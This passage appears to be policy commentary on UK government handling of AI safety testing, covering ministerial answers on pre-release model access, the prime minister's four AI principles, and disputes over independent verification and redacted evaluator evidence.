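Red-teaming can't provide "safety-proof evidence" if that means proof that a model is safe. A law could realistically require a company to submit, before release, its test records, its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable, and an outsider's opinion of both. That would be useful, provided that ministers didn't then describe the model as proven safe.

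The government had been cautious about new requirements. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about making independent safety assessments compulsory before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied that the great majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. This approach works for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can assess where doctors use it, but it works less well for a model that might help someone make a weapon, because regulating at the point of use would be too late to prevent the harm.

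The government also keeps quiet about the testing that already happens. In January, Narayan was asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, and said that the government doesn't give a running commentary on models being tested. If a company promised to let the institute test every model, the public would have no official way of learning whether it had kept that promise.

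By September the tone had changed, and Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the AI Security Institute had written to him the day before, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne (2026) published them with the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

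Under the third principle, independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, perhaps from inside the companies. This partly specifies who does the testing, but not which models the experts would see, for how long, or what would happen if they were alarmed. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation ahead of the UK's 2027 G20 presidency, and the committee wants that presidency to produce a global convention on AI safety.

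Byrne welcomed the principles but cautioned that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that even some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. If the experts are to work inside the companies, someone will have to decide who controls what they publish.
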